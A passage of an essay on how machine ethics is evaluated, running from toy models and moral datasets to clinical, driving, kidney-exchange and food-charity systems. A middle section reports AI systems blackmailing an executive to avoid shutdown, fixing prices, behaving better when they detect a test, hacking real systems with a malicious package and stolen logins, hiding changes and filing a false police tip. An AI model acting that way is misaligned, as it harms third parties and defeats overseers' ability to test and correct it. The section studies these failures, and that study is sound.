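The theorem, though, holds for a real aircraft only if the aircraft and its surroundings behave as the model describes, and it guarantees ethical behavior only if the ranking is right. LaCroix raises the second problem about a later paper on Ethan. Someone must decide what "least unethical" means before anyone can prove that a machine picks the least unethical option. He thinks Ethan's designers seem to mean whatever some part of society finds least unacceptable. A proof can use that standard if the designers state whose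 it is.

Researchers often leave things out of a model deliberately. Anderson and Anderson, for example, call time and probability "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature but may not belong in an ethical principle. They leave other parts of the system to estimate how likely a crash is. A proof that GenEth's principle agrees with all its training cases would therefore still hold even if the car using it badly misjudged the chance of hitting someone.

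Engineers can sometimes deal with a model's omissions by changing the world to fit it. McCarthy (1974), responding to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that the automatic landing system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's position and the runway was sure to be clear. The system could not have landed a plane on an unprepared dirt strip with cows and potholes. Airports keep their runways clear, so the designers did not have to model such obstacles.

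A care home could do something similar by letting a robot give reminders only for pills that a resident can safely miss, and having a nurse deal with every refusal. The designers would then have much less to prove. But the staff would have to keep the assumptions true, for example by updating the robot's list whenever a doctor changed a prescription.

### The experience of the blocks world

Researchers in other areas of AI had to decide what small successes meant long before machine ethics existed. A widely admired example was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT. A person typed commands in ordinary English, and the program stacked colored blocks on a simulated table-top, answered questions about what it had done, and queried commands that were ambiguous or impossible.

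Lighthill praised the work highly but denied that it showed a path to general intelligence. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for slow conversation about a few blocks. The program relied on detailed knowledge of its tiny world, and in a larger one the number of possible combinations would grow explosively. He similarly credited the modest success of chess programs mainly to the people who had written the formulas for evaluating positions. This resembles the objection that a moral program's designers make its moral judgments for it.

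In a reply that the Council printed alongside Lighthill's report, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that basic researchers should be free to pick any problem that makes a useful test bed. But he also defended robots that take their input directly from the real world, because only building them shows researchers how much work people had been doing to prepare the input. Researchers had not realized how messy pictures of three-dimensional scenes are until they tried to make computers interpret them. A program that is given the positions of the blocks as statements doesn't have to interpret a picture, just as a moral program that is given "harm: 2" doesn't have to recognize harm.

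McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defended small domains by pointing to what researchers had learned from them. The first chess programmers assumed, as Lighthill did, that the formula for evaluating positions mattered most. Experiments showed that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered even more, because programs usually went wrong by overlooking a line. This was a discovery about how to solve problems of this type, and it did not depend on the programs being good at anything except chess.

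He was just as critical of his own field, where he said many papers had the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone got a computer to do something new and reported the result without studying how the program worked or why it failed. He also asked the inventors of general-purpose formalisms to express their hopes more cautiously, since several had made predictions that did not come true. Both complaints apply to a machine ethics paper that reports the right verdict on a trolley problem and presents its method as general.

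McDermott described another bad habit, which Ireson-Paine found still common 33 years later. A researcher lists the faults of the first version of a program, then treats the list as a substitute for writing the second. This discourages other researchers from working on the problem, because it looks already solved. In machine ethics, a sentence such as "more cases will refine the principle" may well be true, but it is a prediction about work that nobody has done.

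Lighthill was right that researchers would not reach general conversation by expanding SHRDLU's tabletop world. Programs can now converse about almost anything, but their developers achieved this by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. He was wrong about some of the goals, including handwriting recognition, which he thought was "completely out of reach". A method's failure to scale beyond its toy world is therefore weak evidence that the goal is impossible.

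A small success also doesn't show that more of the same work will reach the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called that assumption the first-step fallacy, and Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared it to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress toward the moon. In 2021 she included the language model GPT-3 among her examples of supposed first steps. Its successors have been far more general, so some first steps do lead to further progress, but researchers learned this by building and testing the larger systems.

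### A defense from the philosophy of science

Scientists in other fields learn from models that are at least as unrealistic as a trolley table. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had too few neighbors of its own kind. Even when he required only about a third of a coin's neighbors to match it, the board soon divided into separate areas. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden argues that such a model can teach us about real cities because it describes an imaginary world that could be real, given what we know about how the actual one works. If segregation appears in many such worlds, with different boards and different rules for moving, we can reasonably suspect the same process in actual cities.

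*Understanding (with) Toy Models*, by Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann (2018), distinguishes models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. A model with one planet and the sun leaves out the rest of the solar system, but physicists can use the theory of gravity to work out how much the omission matters. Such a model can explain how something actually happens. A model without such a theory, like Schelling's, may only show how something could happen, which is still worth knowing.

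A prototype in machine ethics draws on both computing and moral theory. Logic and computer science are well understood, so a small example can explain exactly why a program returned its verdict or why a robot without a memory of its last decision keeps changing its decision. No moral theory has comparable support, so an example about what a machine ought to do can usually show only how a machine could reach an acceptable decision.

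Sugden's defense also suggests that researchers can test a result within the toy world by changing details that should not matter and seeing whether the result stays the same. Winfield's dithering robot may well pass this test, because any machine that makes a fresh choice every half second could have the same trouble with two equally urgent tasks. HERA's verdict on the overloaded boat is less robust, since in the variation with the life ring it depended on which of two equations the author wrote. Anyone who wants to draw a moral lesson from that example first has to explain why one of the equations is right.

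## Have large datasets and language models ended the reliance on small examples?

The Andersons trained GenEth's driving principle on six cases. Since 2020, researchers who work with language models have had datasets with more than 100,000 moral judgments, but each case can still contain very little information.

### Three large collections

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, with over 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common-sense morality. Paid online workers wrote and labeled most of them. Some longer ones come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues left out disputed dilemmas and kept cases on which people mostly agreed, much as the MedEthEx team had done. The best model they tested scored about 71% on ordinary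 test items and under 50% on a set chosen to be hard. In some parts of the test, a model got credit only if it answered a whole group of related items correctly.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined the common-sense part of ETHICS with other datasets into a collection of 1.7 million judgments, again with labels from online workers. They used it to train Delphi, a language model that answered questions about everyday conduct on a public website. Human reviewers accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model without this training. But visitors to the site soon got Delphi to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy.

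Talat, Blix and colleagues replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), and a conference version of their critique followed in 2022. They argued that even if Delphi generalized well, it could only mimic the people whose judgments it had learned. Its answers would resemble a poll of those people, not a general sense of ethics. The journal version of the Delphi paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes the system as predicting the moral judgments of people in the United States. This claim is narrower than the original title suggested, and the evidence supports it better. The paper also reports that Delphi generalized better than off-the-shelf language models but had limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases.

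The third collection, MACHIAVELLI, tests what an agent does over a whole story. Alexander Pan and colleagues presented it in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023) as a set of 134 text-based games with more than half a million scenes. The agent reads each scene and picks from a list of options, and its choices affect what happens later. Pan and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 label the scenes for harms such as deception and injury, after finding that it did this better than online workers. Agents trained to maximize the games' rewards behaved less morally than agents that chose at random. Instructions to behave morally reduced the harm, but usually lowered the rewards somewhat too.

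These results show that training an agent to pursue rewards can make it more harmful, at least in games whose writers sometimes reward betrayal. They are less useful for predicting how the agent would behave at work. A player may reasonably choose to be a villain in a story, and the dataset does not distinguish that from being willing to harm someone.

### What does one item contain?

In some of its best-known answers, Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. The label changed with the reason for the killing, and nobody had to encode each version first.

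The item about saving the child is still small in most of the ways that the trolley table is. A game from MACHIAVELLI is larger in some of them:

| | Killing a bear to save your child | A game from MACHIAVELLI |
|---|---|---|
| Options | One action, with no alternatives such as backing away | A short list in each scene |
| Outcomes | Certain: the child is saved | Often unknown when the agent chooses |
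| Facts | Selected by the person who wrote the item | Selected by the person who wrote the game |
| Decisions | One | Many, with later scenes depending on earlier choices |
| Right answer | Comes from online workers | Comes mostly from GPT-4's labels |

In both, a writer has selected the facts that the system reads. Neither allows an action that the writer did not think of.

### Finding the facts that matter

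Kilov and colleagues tested their criticism of prepackaged scenarios in two experiments with six language models. In the first, they used 12 short cases from published datasets. In the second, they used 12 new cases written in less loaded language, with morally relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones. Words such as "steal" and "lie" reveal what is at stake, as does ending a case with a choice between two options.

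The models and a group of ordinary people did the same five tasks for each case. They listed the morally relevant features, gave each a weight, explained why it mattered, reached an overall judgment, and said what else they would want to know. Other people, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one for each task.

Kilov and colleagues report a coefficient β for each model, which is zero if raters like its answers and the human answers equally. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−β)) turns this into the chance that a rater prefers the model's answer. These are the chances for the first task, listing the relevant features:

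| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any task in the first experiment. In the second, three models were worse than people at finding the relevant features, and two of those were also worse at weighting them. The models still explained their reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did. They were therefore weaker at the part of the task that ready-made cases largely leave out.

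The irrelevant detail may not be the whole explanation, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The models could have seen the published cases in training but not the new ones. Most raters lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. GPT-4o, which did comparatively well in the second experiment, had also helped rewrite that experiment's cases. A cleaner experiment would test the models on the same new cases with and without the irrelevant facts.

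The human standard was also fairly high, because the researchers chose the best of several people's answers to each case. In the second experiment they added answers from professional philosophers, and raters did not prefer these to the other human answers. Either philosophers are no better at these tasks, or ordinary raters do not recognize when they are. Each experiment had only 12 cases, all about conflicts between individuals, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The test shows that ready-made cases can overestimate a model's ability, but not by how much they do so for current models.

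### Does the wording change the verdict?

A person interprets the words of a case before MedEthEx receives it as numbers, and the same numbers always produce the same answer. A language model works from the words directly, so the wording of a case can affect its answer. In 2022 Albrecht and colleagues found that language models could score higher than people on part of the ETHICS dataset and still make moral mistakes that people rarely make. The researchers could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing anything morally important.

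In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder described a more systematic problem. Most of the models they tested were biased toward answering "no". For example, a model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet. People did not show this bias. The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, and traced them to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

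*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests of language models, also reports low moral consistency and a bias toward Western norms. A model that gets a case right once may therefore get it wrong when it is reworded. Researchers can check for this by writing each case in several ways and counting it as correct only if the model gives the same answer every time. This does not test whether the model can handle a richer case.

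### Grading the reasoning

Some researchers now grade a model's reasoning about a case as well as its answer. *MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria written by people. As a hypothetical example, a criterion for the resident who refuses a pill might be that the response considers whether she has already taken it. If two models both advised calling a nurse, this criterion would distinguish one that had noticed the risk of a double dose from one that had not.

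*MoReBench* reports that a model's size and its scores on other reasoning tests did not easily predict its score on the benchmark. That would be a reason to doubt that general progress in AI improves moral reasoning, but *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyzed the benchmark and found that part of the poor result came from how the scoring criteria were worded and what they left out. A model gets no credit for a good point that the criteria don't include.

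The reanalysis concludes that current models can identify the moral facts in a structured dilemma, turn them into considerations and weigh them reasonably, but that a model could do all this and still fail in a messier setting, where it has to work out for itself what matters. The reanalysis recommends giving people and models the same tasks and accepting more than one reasonable approach to a case. It also suggests having models write the grading criteria under human supervision. That might make the criteria more complete, but models and their graders could then overlook the same things.

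Longer lists of criteria would also not settle how the considerations interact. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a research plan in which Haas and colleagues identify this interaction as one of three main problems in evaluating moral competence. A good judgment has to take account of many moral and nonmoral considerations at once and ignore irrelevant ones.

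### Models that say one thing and do another

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by sending emails or running programs. A model's good answer to a written case is limited evidence of how it will behave as an agent, because models don't reliably do what they say is right. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues found that models that refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when they controlled a web browser.

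Steffen Backmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, had models play games in which behaving well lowered their scores. In one type of game, each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. No model behaved morally in every setting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a more direct example in September 2026. Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical, but then fixed prices in a simulated business and rationalized doing so.

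The price-fixing case is only one example, but it shows why testing a model's judgment cannot replace testing its conduct. When a model is asked whether price-fixing is wrong, the practice has already been named and the ethical question raised. In the simulated business, nobody asked about ethics, and price-fixing would help the model reach its goal.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested models from several companies. In their best-known scenario, a model managing email at a fictional firm learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his plan. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But its later case studies describe other failures, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program, so progress on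 a well-known scenario is limited evidence about what a model would do in an unfamiliar one.

### When a model recognizes a test

Unlike the trolley program, language models can often distinguish artificial situations from real ones. Their training data includes text about trolley problems and AI safety tests. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which is the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the people in the study scored 0.92. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for the same ability.

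This matters if models behave differently when they think they are in a test. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, and what a model says doesn't prove what it has recognized, but the gap is large.

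Recognizing tests can also make a model seem to improve when it has not. A hypothetical model does something harmful in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes half of all tests, researchers will measure a failure rate of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. If the next version recognizes 90% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. The failure rate in real use could be 10% for both versions.

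Developers now report on this in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI looks for it in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. But a model may recognize a test without writing that down, and OpenAI has warned that the chain of thought may not stay readable as training continues.

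OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but the scores would look the same if the model's behavior outside tests had not changed either.

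A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes four incidents during exercises in which Claude models had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

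Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Believing the situation was a test was associated with worse behavior here, perhaps because a break-in harms nobody if the victim is imaginary, but with much better behavior in the blackmail scenario. Researchers therefore cannot correct for a model's belief that it is being tested by assuming that the belief always improves its behavior.

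Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. It is hard to say how worrying the 30% is, because a model that would attack only a simulated company may be harmless in practice if it can tell simulated companies from real ones.

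### What records of real use add

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying what models do outside tests. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They selected about 308,000 that called for more than a purely factual answer. A language model then identified 3,307 different values in Claude's responses.

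Many of these values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%. A short list of written dilemmas would not have shown which values come up in ordinary use, or how often. But the study does not establish whether Claude's advice was good, and counting how often a model mentions honesty does not show whether it was honest.

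Records of what agents do can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw, got around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

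Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted a tip saying it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. The model's instructions ruled out creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

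If asked whether it is acceptable to invent evidence in a murder case, Claude Haiku 4.5 would almost certainly say no. But its task was to come up with something to do on a webpage that happened to contain a form, and it had to recognize for itself that detectives would read what it wrote. A written dilemma about false evidence would have missed the failure because it would have told the model about the detectives.

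Such records also have serious gaps. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot fully check its account. Incidents are also hard to find. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. The second covered about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents without also knowing how many similar situations ended well.

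One set of records does include the total number of runs. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The 21% therefore applies to hacking exercises without those safeguards, not to ordinary use.

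A record by itself also cannot show what the model would have done if one fact had been different. After the Python incident, Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Philosophers change trolley cases one detail at a time in much the same way, but Anthropic started from a real incident.

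### How well do language models generalize?

Language models have largely removed the need to encode each case by hand, and unlike GenEth, they do not need new features for each domain. The same model can usually give a sensible response to descriptions of a patient refusing a pill, a speeding driver and a cracked bridge. One system can now discuss moral problems across far more domains than any of the earlier prototypes could.

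There is good evidence that these answers are often as good as people's. The reanalysis of *MoReBench* supports this for structured dilemmas. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column in *The New York Times*. Americans who read both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas rated GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. The newspaper's readers, rather than anyone who had built the model, supplied the dilemmas. However, the ratings show what people find convincing, which may differ from what is right.

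Some evidence about conduct is also encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also resisted attempts to trick it into giving dangerous help, including those by automated attackers that OpenAI had not used in its training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning in a held-out test. These improvements carried over to cases the models had not seen, though OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

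Bad behavior can carry over as well. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples did not mention ethics, but afterward the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. This could not happen in GenEth, because the driving cases it learned from had no effect on its principle for reminding patients to take their medication.

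## What happens when machine ethics is tried on realistic problems?

Some researchers have moved beyond toy examples without using language models. They start from decisions that hospitals, transplant programs and food charities already have to make. Their systems still work from a simplified description of each case, but many of the facts come from other people's records instead of being invented by the researchers.

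### A clinical adviser trained on casebooks

Many hospitals have an ethics committee that advises on difficult cases, such as whether to stop treating a dying patient. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presented METHAD, a program meant to give similar advice. MedEthEx dealt with one type of dilemma, but METHAD also covers children's consent, abortion, advance directives and treatment that is unlikely to help. It returns a number from 0 (strongly against the proposed treatment) to 1 (strongly in favor).

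The user first answers 20 questions, such as how likely the treatment is to lengthen the patient's life and whether the patient can make their own decisions. The answers go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network whose nodes have names people can understand. The answer about decision-making, for example, affects a node for autonomy. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the network repeats this until the values settle. Meier and colleagues set the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the right answers, and combines and alters them to produce better ones.

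The team took 69 cases from published collections. If the book suggested a solution, they used it as the right answer. If not, their own ethicists decided what a committee would most likely recommend. They trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits. It agreed with the chosen answers in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. With so few cases, chance alone makes the second figure uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The results also varied widely by type of case:

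| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Pregnancy, abortion and beginning of life | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

METHAD's best result, 92%, is for a type of case that the researchers had already seen go wrong and had tried to fix. At first, its scores for treating competent patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high, because in many of its training cases a large medical benefit with few side effects had made treatment the right choice. The team then added variations in which the patient's autonomy was decisive. The high agreement in training is also not very informative, since the network has 54 weighted connections and each training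 set had only about 46 original cases, plus variations on them. Meier and colleagues do not compare METHAD with a simple rule, such as following the wishes of any competent patient, so it is hard to tell how much the network contributes.

METHAD simplifies the committee's work in other ways. Someone has to turn the patient's situation into 20 answers, including an estimate of their quality of life. The team left out justice, the fourth of the standard principles of medical ethics, because countries disagree about how to distribute health care fairly. The program can only advise for or against a treatment, so it cannot suggest a compromise such as trying it for a week.

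The project's website, *METHAD*, lists 26 responses from other authors. Some have blunt titles, such as "Disproof of Concept" by Bryan Pilkington and Charles Binkley, and "The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist" by Amelia Barwise and Brian Pickering. Maya Sabatello criticized the absence of disability ethics. Her criticism applies to the question about quality of life because, as Meier and colleagues themselves point out, people without a disability often underestimate how good life with one can be.

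Meier and colleagues ruled out unsupervised use of METHAD for the foreseeable future and suggested using it to train students or give informal guidance. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making in the Health-Care Sector* (Meier and Hein, 2023) described the same design without new results. Neither that paper nor the website mentions any use in a hospital.

### A car that spreads risk

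Critics of trolley cases for self-driving cars argue that real driving is about risk, not certain deaths. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turns that idea into a working planner. Several times during a drive, the program generates many possible trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each point. It estimates how much risk each one would impose on everyone nearby and selects the one with the lowest penalty score.

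The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, which gives the probability. The formula for harm comes from American crash records and uses mass, speed, angle, the area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The team deliberately left out age, gender, and damage to property.

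Each trajectory is penalized for the average risk to everyone, the average difference between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A further principle gives less weight to the risks of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. A maximum acceptable risk can also stop the car from overtaking a cyclist when it could safely wait behind.

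The numbers below are invented to show how the first two parts of the cost combine. A car can take three trajectories past a cyclist, and the worst possible harm is the same in all three. Risks are in hundredths, and the average and the difference have equal weight.

| Trajectory | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
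| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If only A and B are available, the program selects B. The average risk is slightly higher, but the cyclist is much safer, which is the kind of trade-off the designers wanted. If C is also available, the program still selects B, even though C is safer for both people. Philosophers call making things more equal by making someone worse off and nobody better off "leveling down". It happens here because adding to the safer person's risk reduces the difference by more than it raises the average. Giving the difference a quarter of the weight of the average would prevent this, and the program would still select B over A.

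Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, but only as an example. They think society should choose the weights. They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for motion planning research. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and researchers wrote others to be dangerous. The team compared the planner with a selfish version, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk.

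Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner produced lower risks than the selfish one for people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The risks to the car itself were similar. But these figures come from the same risk model that the ethical planner uses to choose trajectories, so its good results are unsurprising. The simulated accidents are a better check, and in them the harm to people outside the car was similar under both planners, though accidents were too rare to show much. The team attributes the discrepancy to this rarity and to inaccuracies in the risk model.

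The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the team did not test the principle about responsibility, which is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. The team also had not yet asked any road users whether the distribution of risk seemed fair. A later paper, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), argues that existing planners neglect whose perspective to use when calculating risk, and proposes a planner that can switch between different road users' perspectives.

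### Public priorities in kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but is not a medical match. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors. Programs in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to find swaps. Several sets of swaps may allow the same number of transplants, and the program then has to choose which patients receive them. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried using the public's priorities to break these ties.

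They first asked 100 online workers which patient characteristics a policy should consider. Eighty responses mentioned age, although the survey had given age as an example. The next most common answers were health-related behavior, such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had previously consumed one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem.

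From these 8,092 choices, the researchers calculated a score for each patient. In their model, the probability that someone chooses patient i over patient j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two scores. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the first patient about 81% of the time. It does not follow that the first patient's life is worth four times as much, because nobody had to choose between saving one patient and saving several. For this reason, the researchers never let the scores reduce the number of transplants.

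The researchers simulated five years of a kidney exchange 20 times with the usual algorithm and 20 times with the new tie-breaking rule. Both found a match for about 62% of pairs, but with the new rule the most favored type of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least favored. Most of the difference affected pairs with blood types that are hard to match. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the exact scores with eight nearly equal numbers in the same order.

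The simulation shows what effect the public's priorities would have, but not whether they are fair. Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange without more detailed patient descriptions, medical advice, and input from patients, donors and hospital staff. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), used the same group's survey data and another simulation. There is no sign that any exchange adopted the priorities.

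### From stakeholder votes to a working food program

412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, came closer to using such a system. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff decided where each donation went, often by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organizations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

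In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues asked the people involved to settle this trade-off. Some of them had also worked on the voting system based on Moral Machine data, and the paper on that system, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), had already mentioned the food project as an application. The Pittsburgh participants were staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organizations judging a service they took part in, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors judged imaginary crashes.

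Over a year, participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program estimated from each person's choices how much that person valued factors such as distance, poverty and the time since the last donation. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and choose whichever version represented them better. This produced 23 individual models. For every donation, each model ranked all the possible recipients and gave them points by position, with the most going to its first choice. The recipient with the highest total came first in the final ranking.

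The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because there were three staff members and eight recipient representatives, each staff member's vote counted about five times as much as each representative's. The people who would eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues gave several reasons, including that the charity did not have their contact details, and relied on the recipient organizations to represent them.

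The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the staff's. The results below, from *WeBuildAI*, include the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all:

| | Staff | Stakeholder models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |

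This is a good test in some respects, because the donations were real and the program was compared with the people who did the job. But the program had an easier task than the staff. It excluded organizations that were closed or did not take that type of food, but it did not have to reach anyone by phone or find a volunteer willing to make the trip, and some of the organizations it chose first might have turned the donation down.

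Lee and colleagues intended to try the system in the field next. Food Rescue Hero, the platform that 412 Food Rescue uses, describes a later tool in its post *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*. The tool, Suggested Nonprofits, gives staff a ranked list of recipients for each donation. The post traces it to research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*, but does not mention stakeholder models or voting, so the tool is probably an offshoot of the project rather than the same system.

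The tool excludes unsuitable organizations and ranks the others higher if they are nearby or have not received food recently. It leaves out local data on food insecurity because the data have gaps in some areas the platform serves. In the 2019 study, the charity's staff gave the most weight to travel time and the last donation, while other groups gave more equal weight to poverty and access to food. One volunteer said she trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave the factors she cared about most. The tool in use is therefore closer to the staff's priorities than to hers, even if missing data are the reason.

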